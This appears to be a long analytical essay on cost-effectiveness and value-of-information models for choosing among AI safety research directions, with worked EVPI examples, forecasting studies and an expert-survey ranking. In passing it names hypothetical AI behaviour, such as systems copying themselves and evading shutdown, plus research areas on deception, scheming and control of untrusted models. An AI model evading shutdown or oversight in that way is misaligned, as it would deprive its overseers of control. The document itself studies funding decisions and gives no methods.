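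Someone who discounts research by 20% a year values one research year today as much as six in eight years' time, when a student might finish a PhD. Someone who thinks research becomes 20% more valuable each year would trade one year today for only 0.23 years then. Their valuations of the same student's work would differ by a factor of about 26. At very low discount rates, the undergraduate stipends become the best of the seven programmes.

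The Center chose a 20% annual discount rate because research fields often grow exponentially at first, so early work has more influence. It suggested that interpretability might have had 20% more researchers if the field had started a year earlier. It also considered a 30% rate plausible, which would reduce the value of research eight years away to about a third of its value at 20%. Others might reply that the most useful safety research needs more advanced AI systems to study. For example, natural language autoencoders rely on a model that can describe internal states in words.

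The Atlas Fellowship's low score calls for particular caution. The model counts only technical AI safety research, while the fellowship had broader aims. The Center contacted the fellowship's organisers about the model's assumptions, but they were too busy to help.

### Checks and uses

The Center compared the programmes with paying for research directly. It estimated that funding a talented scientist to work on trojans for a year would cost $500,000 and produce 84 QARYs, or about 170 per $1 million. The estimate assumes that the scientist is ten times as able as the average researcher and that trojans are ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness. Those assumptions give 100 QARYs before small reductions for timing and productivity.

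One reader looked for the tenfold ability multiplier in the code but found that every ability setting in the parameter files, and the average ability the code printed, was one. The reader asked where the ten came from. The published score of 84 per $1 million for direct funding does seem to include the multiplier, perhaps under another name. Without it, direct funding would score only 17, below the student group and even the summer course. The reader could find this discrepancy because the code was published, which is a good argument for publishing code, but it should be clear where such an important assumption enters the model.

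It is unclear whether the models changed the Center's programmes. The Center had already replaced the summer course when it published the course's low score, so the score may have confirmed that decision rather than prompted it.

The models did contribute to the case for one project. In December 2023 the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which supported AI safety groups at universities, was planning a separate project for them. *Strategic Vision for AIS Group Support* (Covarrubias, 2023) cited the Center's models as early evidence that recruiting people into the field was especially cost-effective. Covarrubias also called the existing models "still pretty simplistic" and suspected that they missed some of the ways student groups influence other people. By April 2024 CEA had hired Agustín Covarrubias to set up the project and was looking for a second co-founder. The models were one of several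 reasons for the project, and nothing in the plan suggests that a different QARY figure would have stopped it.

Someone else estimated that AI Safety Camp, which helps new researchers start projects, produces about 75 QARYs per $1 million. They noted that a three-year delay before participants began research would halve the figure.

### Two slips in a five-number estimate

Nuño Sempere's *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy’s 2018 AI safety grants* (2022) includes a much shorter model, which estimates the benefit of GovAI, an AI governance research group then at Oxford. Sempere offered it as an alternative to having researchers compare grants directly. The model multiplies the probabilities of a series of events that would give GovAI influence, starting with the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human-level ability across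 most tasks. GovAI's former head, Allan Dafoe, had moved to DeepMind, an AI company in London, so the estimate concerned AGI that DeepMind would build in Britain.

Sempere first used single numbers and then ranges, which the software treated as lognormal distributions cut off at 100%. The last column below gives the recalculated mean of each range.

| Input | Single number | Range | Mean of range |
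|---|---|---|---|
| AGI before 2030 | 12% | 1% to 30% | 9% |
| In Britain, if so | 30% | 10% to 50% | 25% |
| By DeepMind, if so | 90% | 80% to 100% | 89% |
| Added chance that it goes well | 5 points | 0.1 to 10 points | 2.6 points |

The single-number estimates multiply to 0.162 percentage points, or 16.2 basis points, but Sempere published 8.1 basis points, exactly half. Sempere listed an initial 50% chance that AGI would go well, which GovAI raised to 55%. The calculation seems to have multiplied by the initial 50% as well as by the five-point increase, which probably explains the discrepancy.

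The ranges give a mean of about 5.2 basis points, but Sempere published 52, which looks like a misplaced decimal point. A few lines later the estimate is 72 basis points, without explanation.

The errors reverse the comparison between the two methods. In the published version, using ranges made GovAI look six times better. After recalculation, using them makes GovAI look about a third as good, mainly because Sempere lowered the added chance that AGI would go well when writing the range. Sempere said nobody should be surprised if such estimates differed by about a factor of ten. That is reasonable, but it also makes a tenfold arithmetic error hard to spot from the result.

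Sempere's conclusion that GovAI was an outstanding opportunity still holds after the correction. Sempere used another writer's estimate that cutting existential risk by one basis point was worth $100 million to $1 billion. At 5.2 basis points, GovAI would be worth $520 million to $5.2 billion, far more than the 2018 grant of about $430,000. But the same error could easily change the choice between two research directions whose estimates differ by a factor of two. Multiplying the means by hand takes a minute and would have caught both errors.

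Commenters were more interested in whether the inputs were realistic. One thought the estimate was too optimistic and objected that it left out GovAI's most important effect, bringing people into the field. Sempere replied that even a rough estimate was meaningful, although the increase of five percentage points might really be less than 0.5. Sempere made the estimate four years after the grant and did not connect it to any new funding decision.

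### Comparing AI safety with other causes

Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organisation, built a Monte Carlo model to compare work on global health, animal welfare and existential risk. It measures benefits in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), where averting one DALY equals adding a year of healthy life. Users choose a distribution for each input, and the program draws 150,000 samples.

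The existential risk part of the model represents a project as a small change in the yearly risk of a catastrophe. It can help a donor compare AI safety with malaria prevention, but a donor comparing interpretability with AI control would have to supply their own estimates of how much each changes that risk.

When the model allowed for a long future, 150,000 samples were not enough to tell whether work on existential risk was good or bad on average. The mean was positive in some runs and negative in others, and it stabilized only after billions of samples. In most samples the project changes nothing, but in a few it prevents or causes extinction, which affects enormous numbers of future lives. If a project makes a difference in one sample in 100,000, then 150,000 samples will contain only one or two such cases, and a single case in which the project causes extinction can make the average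 negative.

The authors called the model "an inadequate tool for definitive comparisons". It leaves out many kinds of project and samples every input independently, and its results depend on where users set the limits of their distributions. Some results that were too rare and extreme to fit on the authors' charts accounted for much of the expected value. By default, the model covers only the next thousand years. Extending that period and allowing for rapid space settlement makes existential risk work look extremely valuable, even if that future is unlikely.

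A separate module, which covers only global health and animal welfare, estimates the value of research projects that could move money from one intervention to a better one. As an invented example, suppose a $100,000 study has a 20% chance of finding a better intervention, and donors then have a 50% chance of moving $5 million to it from work that averts 10 DALYs per $1,000. If the better intervention averts 12 DALYs per $1,000, the study has a 10% chance of averting an extra 10,000 DALYs, for an expected gain of 1,000. Spending the $100,000 directly on the original work would also avert 1,000 DALYs, so the study only breaks even.

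This approach is helpful for thinking about research because it accounts for adoption and the alternative use of the money. It is harder to apply to alignment because a health charity can estimate how many DALYs its current work averts, but an alignment funder has no comparable figure for either the old research direction or the new one.

Rethink Priorities built the module to assess its own potential research projects. In May 2026 it began using a cross-cause model to allocate donations through its new Cross-Cause Fund, which pools them and divides them among existing funds for global health, animal welfare and global catastrophic risks (Rethink Priorities, 2026). The model covers uncertainty about ethics, attitudes to risk, AI and the effects of each giving opportunity. Donors can also enter their own views in a tool called Donor Compass and get a personal allocation.

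The fund has since made its first payments, which is a much clearer link between a model and a spending decision than exists for the Center for AI Safety's models or Sempere's estimate. However, Rethink Priorities evaluates whole funds, based on the interventions they support, so the managers of the receiving funds still have to decide which AI safety projects to back. *Cross cause fund our first distribution round* describes both the model and the range of funds it covers as works in progress.

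The model's inputs drew a common criticism. A reader of Rethink Priorities' announcement admired the work but wanted a more balanced team, and worried that half the researchers had been strong advocates of animal welfare work while none seemed to have a special interest in global health. Many of the inputs are judgments that no data can settle, so it matters who makes them, although a team's background does not show that its numbers are wrong.

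### Alignment in general, or alignment to animals

*Cost-effectiveness model for AI alignment-to-animals vs. alignment-in-general* (Dickens, March 2026) comes closer to comparing two kinds of alignment work. Dickens asked whether a dollar does more good funding research on making advanced AI follow any goal safely or on making it care about animals. The animal-focused research matters only if somebody solves the general problem and the resulting AI would not be good for animals anyway.

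Dickens wrote an outline, had an AI tool turn it into a Squiggle model, then corrected the model and chose all the inputs. The main ones were:

- The cost of solving general alignment was between $1 billion and $1 trillion, with a 75% chance that it was above $32 billion.
- The chance of solving it was 12%. Dickens calculated this by comparing the cost with likely total spending.
- Aligning AI to animals was 3 to 30 times cheaper.
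- A dollar spent on the animal problem, which had received almost nothing so far, counted as 1 to 10 dollars because it would attract others to the field. General alignment got no such multiplier.
- The chance that an aligned AI would be good for animals by default was 70%.

The model assumes that the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to the total cost of solving the problem. Under the logarithmic returns discussed earlier, that value would be inversely proportional to the amount already spent, so funding almost any untouched problem would look extraordinarily valuable. Using the total cost avoids this.

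Dickens found that work on alignment to animals made 1.7 times as much progress per dollar, with a 90% interval from 0.22 to 5.1. As a check by hand, multiplying the mean cost advantage (about 12), the mean multiplier for attracting others (about 4), the 12% chance of solving alignment, and the 30% chance that aligned AI is not good for animals by default gives about 1.8. In a second comparison, which counted only benefits to animals, the ratio was 2.7, with an interval from 0.34 to 7.9.

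Both leads depend on the multiplier, which Dickens chose by intuition. With the multiplier fixed at 1, general alignment work becomes 1.5 times better for animals per dollar. The two kinds of work are equally good on that measure when the average multiplier is about 1.5. Without relying on the calculation, Dickens also thought the chance of solving alignment might be nearer 20% than 12%. Using 20% would raise the first result from 1.7 to almost 3.

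The model also treats alignment research as one activity, with no separate estimates for different approaches. Dickens pointed out that some approaches are probably more likely than others to produce AI that cares about animals, so a researcher could help animals by choosing among them. Modelling that choice would require an estimate for each approach.

Unusually, Dickens recorded what changed as a result of the model. Dickens had already ranked campaigning for a pause in AI development above extra alignment research, but was unsure how it compared with alignment to animals. The model gave weak evidence that alignment to animals was not dramatically better than alignment research, so Dickens concluded that campaigning for a pause was probably better than both. This is a modest and sensible use of a close result. However, the model never estimated the value of a pause, so the conclusion depends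 on the earlier judgment that campaigning for one was better than alignment research by a large enough margin.

Other recent models are rougher. One compared the cost-effectiveness of AnimalHarmBench, a test of how AI systems treat animal welfare, with that of conventional animal advocacy. Its author described the inputs as extremely made-up. A reply put the benchmark's cost at about $30,000, roughly a tenth of the assumed figure. This lower figure left out earlier work and any cost to AI companies of using the test. Asking the people who had done the work changed the cost estimate about tenfold, even though cost is usually one of the easier inputs to find out.

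Longterm Wiki, an AI-assisted reference site on AI safety and related subjects, modelled its own value and produced a central estimate of $100,000 to $500,000 a year. The estimate would have been much higher if better information reliably led to better decisions. But the model drew on the track records of the charity evaluator GiveWell, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours and think tanks, which suggested that information changes people's behaviour far less than its producers expect.

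## Value of information: what a study is worth before it is run

Longterm Wiki's estimate of its own value depended on how often better information leads to better decisions. A funder can make a similar estimate for a single study before paying for it. The study's value of information is how much its answer is expected to improve the choice between research directions. This value is greatest when the answer is certain to be right, so the most that any study of the question can be worth is the expected value of perfect information (EVPI). EVPI is the expected value of choosing after learning the right answer, minus the expected value of the best choice available now.

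In the earlier example of two invented proposals, direction A has a 50% chance of cutting the risk of an AI catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, and direction B has a 10% chance of cutting it by 0.4 points. Suppose B rests on a core assumption, perhaps that a method for reading the internal states of small models will also work on much larger ones. B succeeds exactly when the assumption is true, so the assumption has a 10% chance of being true. Without more information, the funder should choose A and expect a reduction of 0.05 points.

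If the funder could learn the truth about B's assumption first, one of two things would happen:

- There is a 10% chance that the assumption is true. The funder then chooses B and cuts the risk by 0.4 points.
- There is a 90% chance that it is false. The funder then chooses A and expects a cut of 0.05 points.

With perfect information, the average result is 0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.085 points, so the EVPI is 0.085 − 0.05 = 0.035 points. Funding A yields 0.005 points per million dollars, so perfect information is worth as much as another $7 million spent at that rate. All of the study's value comes from the 10% chance that it leads the funder to switch to an option eight times as good, since otherwise it confirms the plan to fund A.

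### Pilots that can be wrong

Most real studies are pilots, small trials that give inconclusive evidence. Suppose a pilot of B has an 80% chance of a positive result if the assumption is true (its sensitivity) and a 20% chance if the assumption is false (its false-positive rate). The overall chance of a positive result is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 26%. Eight of those 26 percentage points come from cases where the assumption is true, so a positive result raises B's chance of success from 10% to 8/26, or 31%. B is then worth 0.123 points, and the funder should switch to it, even though B will still probably fail. A negative result lowers B's chance of success to 2.7%, and the funder stays with A.

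Choosing after the pilot therefore gives 0.26 × 0.123 + 0.74 × 0.05 = 0.069 points. The pilot is worth 0.019 points, a little over half the EVPI, so the funder should pay up to $3.8 million for it.

For any pilot of B that is good enough to act on, the sum simplifies to:

value of the pilot = 0.035 × sensitivity − 0.045 × false-positive rate

The assumption has a 10% chance of being true. If it is true, a correct positive result moves the money from A to a version of B that works, which gains 0.35 points. If it is false, which is 90% likely, a false positive moves the money to a version of B that fails, which loses A's 0.05 points. False positives greatly reduce the pilot's value because the assumption is probably false. If B's supporters run the pilot and their enthusiasm raises the false-positive rate from 20% to 50%, the pilot's value falls from $3.8 million to $1.1 million.

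Waiting for the result also reduces the pilot's value. The deadline used earlier has a 10% chance of arriving each year, so a pilot that delays the main project by a year lowers the 0.069 points to 0.062. The pilot is then worth 0.012 points instead of 0.019.

### When the answer makes no difference

Information that cannot change the choice, such as whether A's chance of success is 50% or 60%, is worth nothing to the person choosing. A study can change the funder's beliefs and still have no value for the decision. Suppose a weaker pilot of B has a sensitivity of 60% and a false-positive rate of 50%. A positive result raises B's chance of success from 10% to 11.8%, but B needs 12.5% to tie with A, so the funder still funds A. The pilot can't improve this decision, though it might help the researchers or another funder with different alternatives.

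The values of separate studies don't simply add up. Learning whether A will succeed is worth 0.02 points on its own, because the funder can switch to B if A is going to fail. But it is worth nothing to a funder who already knows whether B's assumption is true. If the assumption is true, B is the better choice whether or not A will succeed, and if it is false, only A has any chance. The study would still be useful to a funder who could put the $10 million to a third use if both directions were going to fail.

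EVPI can also show which input is most worth studying in the earlier Monte Carlo model, where A was slightly ahead of B. The table shows the value of learning each of four inputs exactly before choosing, with the other inputs held at their means and B's benefit held at 0.04 points.

| Input learned first | EVPI (points) | Worth paying up to |
|---|---|---|
| Risk reduction if adopted | 0.020 | $4.7 million |
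| Chance of a usable result | 0.0027 | $600,000 |
| Chance of adoption | 0.0009 | $200,000 |
| Chance it would have happened anyway | 0.0008 | $200,000 |

Learning the size of the risk reduction is worth far more than learning the rest because its range is so wide. In about three cases out of four, the funder would find that A's payoff was too small and switch to B. But the risk reduction is also the hardest of the four to study. A pilot can show whether a technique works on today's models, and a few conversations with AI companies can show whether they would adopt it. No experiment measures how much the technique would reduce the chance of a catastrophe, because no such catastrophe has ever happened.

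### Asteroids, comets and nuclear war

Barrett (2017), in *Value of GCR Information*, faced this problem for global catastrophic risks (GCRs), which are risks of events that could badly damage or destroy civilisation. Analysts usually calculate the value of information in money or some similar unit, which means deciding what it is worth to prevent a catastrophe. Published answers to that question run from $10 billion to infinity. Barrett, of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, avoided it by asking how much a funder could spend on research before the whole package, research included, became less cost-effective than acting without it. The formula takes an average over Monte Carlo draws:

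value of research = cost of the best option now × (risk reduction after research / risk reduction of the best option now) − cost of the option chosen after research

For directions A and B, this gives 10 × (0.085 / 0.05) − 10, or $7 million, the same answer as before.

Barrett's illustration has three dangers: asteroids that telescopes can see, dark comets that they mostly can't, and nuclear war. Two measures could reduce them, and Barrett assumed that each would prevent between 10% and 90% of the catastrophes it applies to.

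| | Tracking and redirecting asteroids | A year's food for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $7.5 billion | $1.8 trillion |
| Dangers it reduces | Visible asteroids | All three |
| Chance of being more cost-effective, counting nuclear war | 20% | 80% |
| Chance of being more cost-effective, leaving it out | 99.9% | 0.1% |

Perfect information was worth $2 billion when the model included nuclear war and $400 million when it didn't. Barrett calls the model purely notional. Without nuclear war, redirecting asteroids was the better option in all but about one draw in 1,000, so the whole $400 million seems to come from about ten of the 10,000 draws. In those draws, the stockpile was so effective that matching its benefit at the cost-effectiveness of redirection would have cost, on average, about $400 billion more than the stockpile. A second run could easily have had five or 15 such draws, so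 the $400 million estimate is unreliable.

Much of the approach carries over to AI. An alignment funder has no agreed price for a percentage point of risk either, and can use the formula without one. Adding nuclear war reversed the ranking and multiplied the value of research by five, which shows the risk of valuing a direction by only one of its uses. Interpretability, for instance, might help people audit a model before release and investigate an incident afterwards. Barrett also recommends starting with a broad, shallow model of every option, then using value of information to decide which parts to refine. This would suit a funder comparing 21 research directions with little time for each.

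The inputs are harder to carry over to alignment research. Barrett could take the frequency of asteroid impacts from sky surveys, but had only a rough range for the probability of nuclear war, between 0 and 1 in 1,000 per year, and that range dominated the results. Most inputs for alignment research are also available only as rough ranges. The expected value of perfect information (EVPI) tends to grow as these ranges widen, so an analyst who widens them out of modesty will conclude that more research is needed.

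Barrett claims that research can be valuable even if the best option is the same before and after it, as long as it reduces uncertainty. This conflicts with the usual definition of EVPI, which is the better guide here because if the money goes to A whatever the study finds, the risk falls by the same expected amount with or without the study.

### Finding questions that change people's minds

These calculations start from a question that somebody has already thought of. The Forecasting Research Institute tried to find good questions systematically. From May 2022 to October 2023, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (*Conditional Trees*, 2024) held interviews of about an hour each with 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. Interviewees first gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100.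 For each of 2030, 2050 and 2070, they then named events that were at least 10% likely to happen by that year and would change their probability of extinction a lot. A conditional tree is the resulting diagram of events and updated probabilities.

The team turned the interviews into 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each. The team used their answers, and those of colleagues standing in for worried experts, to shorten the list. The superforecasters then spent about 20 minutes on each remaining question, estimating how likely the event was and how likely extinction would be if it happened.

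The score for each question is the expected change in the forecaster's belief. If the current probability of extinction is p and a "yes" would change it to q, the size of that change is:

q × ln(q / p) + (1 − q) × ln((1 − q) / (1 − p))

The same formula gives the size of the change after a "no". The score is the average of the two changes, weighted by the chances of "yes" and "no". McCaslin and colleagues divided this score by the highest possible one, which a question would get if its answer settled whether extinction happens.

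*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the institute's companion study by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, illustrates the scale with an example. Alice thinks there is a 20% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe, and a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will be able to copy itself and avoid shutdown. Learning that AI will have this ability by 2030 would raise her estimate of catastrophe to 28%, and learning that it won't would lower it to 15.7%. The two changes score 0.0184 and 0.0061, and their average, weighted by the probability she gives each answer, is 0.0104. The maximum for someone who starts at 20% is 0.50, so the question scores 2.1% of the maximum. The best questions in the study scored about the same with a typical worried participant.

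For comparison, McCaslin and colleagues also scored ten of the most popular AI questions on the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold. Among questions with answers due by 2030, those from the interviews scored nine times as high on average as the popular ones. The highest-scoring question overall, at 6.34%, was whether, by 2050, AI would unintentionally kill more than a million people and the world would fail to respond effectively. The highest-scoring popular question, at 0.28%, was whether OpenAI, which disbanded its superalignment team in May 2024, would announce by mid-2027 that it had solved the core technical problems of superalignment (aligning AI systems much more capable than people).

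The ninefold difference was statistically significant, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. Most of the interview questions in the comparison had been screened for informativeness, while the others were included because people liked forecasting them. A single forecaster could also determine a question's score. The second-highest-scoring question, at 3.55%, asked whether AI systems would shut large numbers of people out of things like bank accounts, voting or housing by 2030. One forecaster gave this a 0.5% chance but thought it would raise the probability of extinction from 0.1% to 10%, so the question scored 25% of the maximum for that forecaster. Its scores for the other seven averaged about 0.5%.

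The scores weren't stable over time, either. For the questions due by 2030, people's one-minute scores had a correlation of only 0.03 with the 20-minute scores they gave two months later. Some of the wording had changed, and people should change some answers when they think for longer. But a funder who had commissioned a study based on the first round would have found little support for it in the second.

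### Changing a belief or changing a decision

Unlike EVPI, the institute's "value of information" score measures how much an answer is expected to change someone's probability of catastrophe, whether or not anyone would then act differently.

Suppose Alice is choosing between directions A and B, and that AI systems able to copy themselves would make both directions more valuable in the same proportion. Learning whether AI systems can copy themselves would move her estimate of the risk of catastrophe by several percentage points, but A would stay ahead of B, so the answer is worth nothing for this decision. The question of whether B's core assumption is true has an EVPI of 0.035 points, equivalent to $7 million. Yet even if Alice acts on the answer, the risk of catastrophe will differ by only 0.35 points between "yes" and "no", so this question scores about 0.0007% of the maximum on the institute's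 measure, roughly 3,000 times less than the question about copying.

A funder could keep the interviews but replace the question about extinction. The interviewer could ask what would change the expert's estimates of how much A and B would each achieve, instead of what would change the expert's probability of catastrophe. The answers could be used directly in an EVPI calculation. The institute says the method's main drawback is the labour it requires, and suggests writing only one or two questions per interview and using language models for some of the work.

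These forecasts also call for caution because it is unclear whether a warning should raise or lower the estimated risk. A commenter on the institute's summary of the study was surprised that experts thought extinction more than twice as likely if AI shut people out of important services by 2030 than if it didn't, since such a scare might push governments to take the danger seriously and so reduce the risk. The Forecasting Research Institute replied that only four to six experts had answered each question, and that a similar group had expected lower risk after a different warning, in which AI killed growing numbers of people. The data in Rosenberg and colleagues are less consistent than this reply suggests. Worried participants had a median estimate of 25% at the start of the project. When they spent about ten minutes on the question of escalating disasters, their median rose to 37% if the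 disasters happened. When they spent about an hour on a version of the same question, it fell to 17%.

One difficulty is that an event can be both a sign of danger and a cause of safety. Rosenberg and colleagues believe that most participants took both into account, so their answers don't isolate the event's own effect, which a funder needs to know when deciding whether to pay for a demonstration of dangerous AI behaviour.

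### Worried people and sceptics want different evidence

The figures in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* come from an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out what would resolve their disagreement. In April and May 2023, the institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI risk and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. The two groups spent eight weeks reading, arguing and forecasting. By the end, the worried group's median estimate of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%.

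The table gives the median scores, as a percentage of the maximum, for some of the questions about what would happen by 2030.

| Question | Worried | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of catastrophe | 2.43% | 0% |
| Major powers declare war on each other and stay at war for a year | 2.04% | 0% |
| Experts accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 1.51% | 0.01% |
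| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and evade shutdown | 1.35% | 0.90% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction risk at 5% or more | 0.43% | 1.15% |
| Superforecasters expect technology that could cause extinction by 2100 | 0% | 0.45% |

An accepted solution to alignment would cut the worried group's median from 25% to 2% and leave the sceptics' median unchanged. Many sceptics doubted that AI could kill everyone or would develop harmful goals, so solving alignment would not reassure them. The sceptics paid more attention to lethal technologies and to demonstrations of dangerous behaviour. Only the question about evaluators scored near 1% or higher with both groups.

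Each group's top question was whether people like them would change their minds. That is reasonable, since respected colleagues who did so would presumably have learned something important. But a funder can't use the question to decide what to study, because nobody has specified what evidence would persuade those colleagues.

These differences matter to any funder whose board includes both kinds of people. A theoretical result might persuade half the board to move money and leave the other half asking for an experiment. If moving money requires a majority, the theoretical study may have no value for the decision. A less dramatic test that both halves would accept can be better to fund.

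Even so, the board shouldn't expect one test to produce agreement. The two groups expected the answer to the question about evaluators to narrow their disagreement the most, but only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5 for a typical pair. The Forecasting Research Institute pointed out that this is nearly inevitable, because people who knew of a single question that would resolve most of their disagreement would already disagree less.

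Most of the questions run until 2030, but AI has progressed quickly on some of them. In 2023 the worried group's median chance that AI would solve novel mathematical problems by 2030 was 10%, and the sceptics' was 20%. AI systems have since solved several famous ones. The participants' own forecasts imply that this should hardly affect the sceptics and should make the worried group slightly less worried, lowering its median from 25% to 20%. Asking the same people again would test the method's assumption that they change their minds in the way they predicted.

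### When AI agents run the pilots

AI agents can now do part of the work of a pilot, such as writing code and running experiments. If a researcher uses $2,400 of AI a day, the cost over 250 working days is $600,000, more than the $500,000 that the Center for AI Safety estimated for a year of a talented scientist's work. The saving comes from needing fewer days. A researcher who finishes a pilot in four weeks would use about $48,000 of AI, a little over 1% of the $3.8 million that the pilot of B is worth. With the 10% yearly deadline, cutting the pilot from a year to a month also raises its value from 0.012 points to 0.018.

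Lower prices also justify weaker pilots. One with a sensitivity of 60% and a false-positive rate of 40% is worth 0.003 points, or $600,000, so a funder should refuse it at $2 million and accept it at $200,000. The pilot with a false-positive rate of 50% is still worth nothing, so the funder shouldn't wait for its result even if it is free.

A single cheap pilot can be worthless for testing a long shot, even when several together would be valuable. Suppose B's assumption had only a 2% chance of being true. A positive result from the original pilot, which has 80% sensitivity and a 20% false-positive rate, would raise that chance to 7.5%. B needs 12.5%, so the pilot would be worth nothing. But if agents could run three independent pilots, three positive results would raise the chance to 57%. The set would be worth about 0.003 points, or $640,000, because the funder would switch only if all three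 were positive.

This works only if the three pilots make their mistakes independently. If three agents follow the same plan, use the same small model and share the same bug, they will tend to be wrong together, and the second and third results will add almost nothing. Agents can also make a single pilot less reliable. If unnoticed errors in their code raised the original pilot's false-positive rate from 20% to 40%, the pilot's value would fall from $3.8 million to $2 million. A funder should therefore spend some of the money that agents save on checking positive results.

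Some core assumptions can't be tested by any pilot today. If B depends on whether a method will work on models much larger than any that exist, the method can pass a test on current models for reasons that don't apply to larger ones, and more tests on the same models would have the same problem. The funder would do better to pay for tests at several model sizes and see whether the method gets worse as the models grow.

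## Expert surveys that rank research directions

A funder who can't run a pilot on every research direction can ask experts which ones look best. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, did this for technical research on AI reliability and security between December 2024 and March 2025. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan et al., 2025) describes the result as the first ranking of its kind.

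They divided the field into 105 areas and invited 515 researchers, mostly authors of papers that they had chosen as examples of work in each area. Only 53 responded. Each respondent picked the categories they knew and rated areas within them, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), on two statements:

- **Importance:** Solving the area's main problems, and putting the solutions into use, would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI. Severe harm meant more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic impact.
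- **Tractability:** About $10 million of extra funding over two years would produce significant, measurable progress on those problems.

O'Brien and colleagues averaged each area's two sets of ratings and multiplied the averages to get a "promise" score out of 25. These were the top five areas, with the number of ratings in brackets.

| Area | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
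| Forecasting new capabilities as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Tests of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| Tests for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| Oversight and monitoring of AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| Tests of hacking ability | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |

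Respondents rated another nine areas, most of them involving security, as important but harder to advance with $10 million. Controlling access to models scored 4.75 for importance and 2.75 for tractability, securing the supply chain scored 4.57 and 3.00, and preventing models from copying themselves out of a developer's systems scored 4.00 and 2.75. Only access control and self-copying averaged below the neutral point of 3 for tractability, so "intractable" would be too strong a word for most of the group. O'Brien and colleagues suggest larger programmes lasting several years for such work.

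The ranking also splits up the research directions that compete for alignment funding. Within interpretability, checking and applying existing methods came 13th, while analysing a network's features and circuits came 60th. Within scalable oversight, debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge, came 32nd, and training models on feedback from other AI systems came 69th. Control of untrusted models came 15th. Whether interpretability ranks above scalable oversight therefore depends on which part of each a funder compares.

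### How firm the ranking is

The top area's position depends on very few people's ratings. Three people rated its importance, all giving it a 5, and four rated its tractability, so at least one person rated only its tractability. If that person had given it a 4 for importance, its promise score would have fallen to 20.19, level with third place. A 3 would have lowered the score to 19.13, level with tests of hacking ability.

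Agent oversight, in fourth place, has nine ratings on each question. It is also one of the few areas for which O'Brien and colleagues published the variance of the ratings, which was 0.50 for importance and 0.44 for tractability. From these we can calculate a standard error, the typical error that comes from asking nine experts instead of a great many. Dividing each variance by nine and taking the square root gives 0.24 for importance and 0.22 for tractability. The standard error of the promise score is then:

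√((4.22 × 0.24)² + (4.67 × 0.22)²) ≈ 1.4

This assumes the errors in the two averages are independent. If people who think an area is important also tend to think it is tractable, the error is larger.

Control of untrusted models scored 17.0, 2.7 points less than agent oversight. If its standard error is also 1.4, the standard error of the difference is 2.0, so a gap of 2.7 could easily be due to chance. By the usual standard of two standard errors, agent oversight is clearly ahead only of areas that scored at least four points less, which begin at about 22nd place. Most other comparisons would be less certain, because agent oversight is one of the five areas on which respondents agreed most. Building verifiable AI architectures, the area with the most disagreement, has a standard error of about 2.5 even with 12 ratings. The survey results can be used to distinguish the top of the list from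 the bottom, but the order within the top 20 is unreliable. With so few ratings, the highest score probably reflects some luck as well as merit.

Two areas in the published top 15 also fail the survey's stated rule for inclusion. O'Brien and colleagues say they included only areas that averaged at least 4 on both questions, but safety in multi-agent interactions averaged 3.86 for tractability and the study of how language models reason averaged 3.50. The latter also appears on their list of important areas with lower tractability. Exactly 15 areas do meet the rule, so applying it would have replaced these two with communication protocols, ranked 16th, and aligning AI with many people's differing values, ranked 19th.

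Another 29 areas are missing from the ranking because two or fewer people rated them on one of the questions. They include tests of how well AI can automate AI research and every area in fairness, accountability, ethics and privacy. Their absence reflects who answered the survey, so it doesn't indicate how valuable the work is.

Another problem is that respondents rated only their own fields, so each area's score comes from a different group of people. If one group is half a point more generous than another on each question, an area that would have averaged 4 on both questions averages 4.5 instead. Its score rises from 16 to 20.25, which moves it from 19th place to second. Respondents may also have favoured their own work, which can't be checked because the survey was anonymous. Not all of them did, since the three people who rated research on how neural networks optimise gave it 2.00 for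 importance and 2.33 for tractability, the lowest combination in the survey.

### What a promise score measures

The ratings measure how strongly experts agree with statements that are vague about amounts. One expert might be certain that an area would cut the risk of severe harm by a tenth, and another that it would cut the risk by half, yet both could strongly agree that the reduction is significant. A rating of 4 could mean that a large reduction is likely or that a moderate one is certain, so an average of these ratings is neither a probability nor an amount of risk.

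Multiplying experts' answers on importance and tractability doesn't give a benefit per dollar. Experts rate importance assuming that researchers have solved the problem and that companies use the solution. They rate tractability by progress, which may stop far short of a solution. The product leaves out the chance that $10 million leads to something usable, the chance that companies adopt it, and the chance that it would have happened anyway.

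In an invented example, two areas both average 5 for importance and 4 for tractability, so both have a promise score of 20. In the first, $10 million adds 20 percentage points to the chance of solving a problem, and a solution would cut the risk by 0.5 percentage points. The expected benefit is 0.1 percentage points. In the second, $10 million produces several good papers but adds only one percentage point to the chance of a solution, which would cut the risk by 0.05 percentage points. The expected benefit is 0.0005 percentage points, 200 times less than in the first.

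Like the dots, the scale compresses differences. The highest score in the survey is only 4.6 times the lowest, and no respondent could have expressed a hundredfold difference like the one in the Center for AI Safety's relevance weights.

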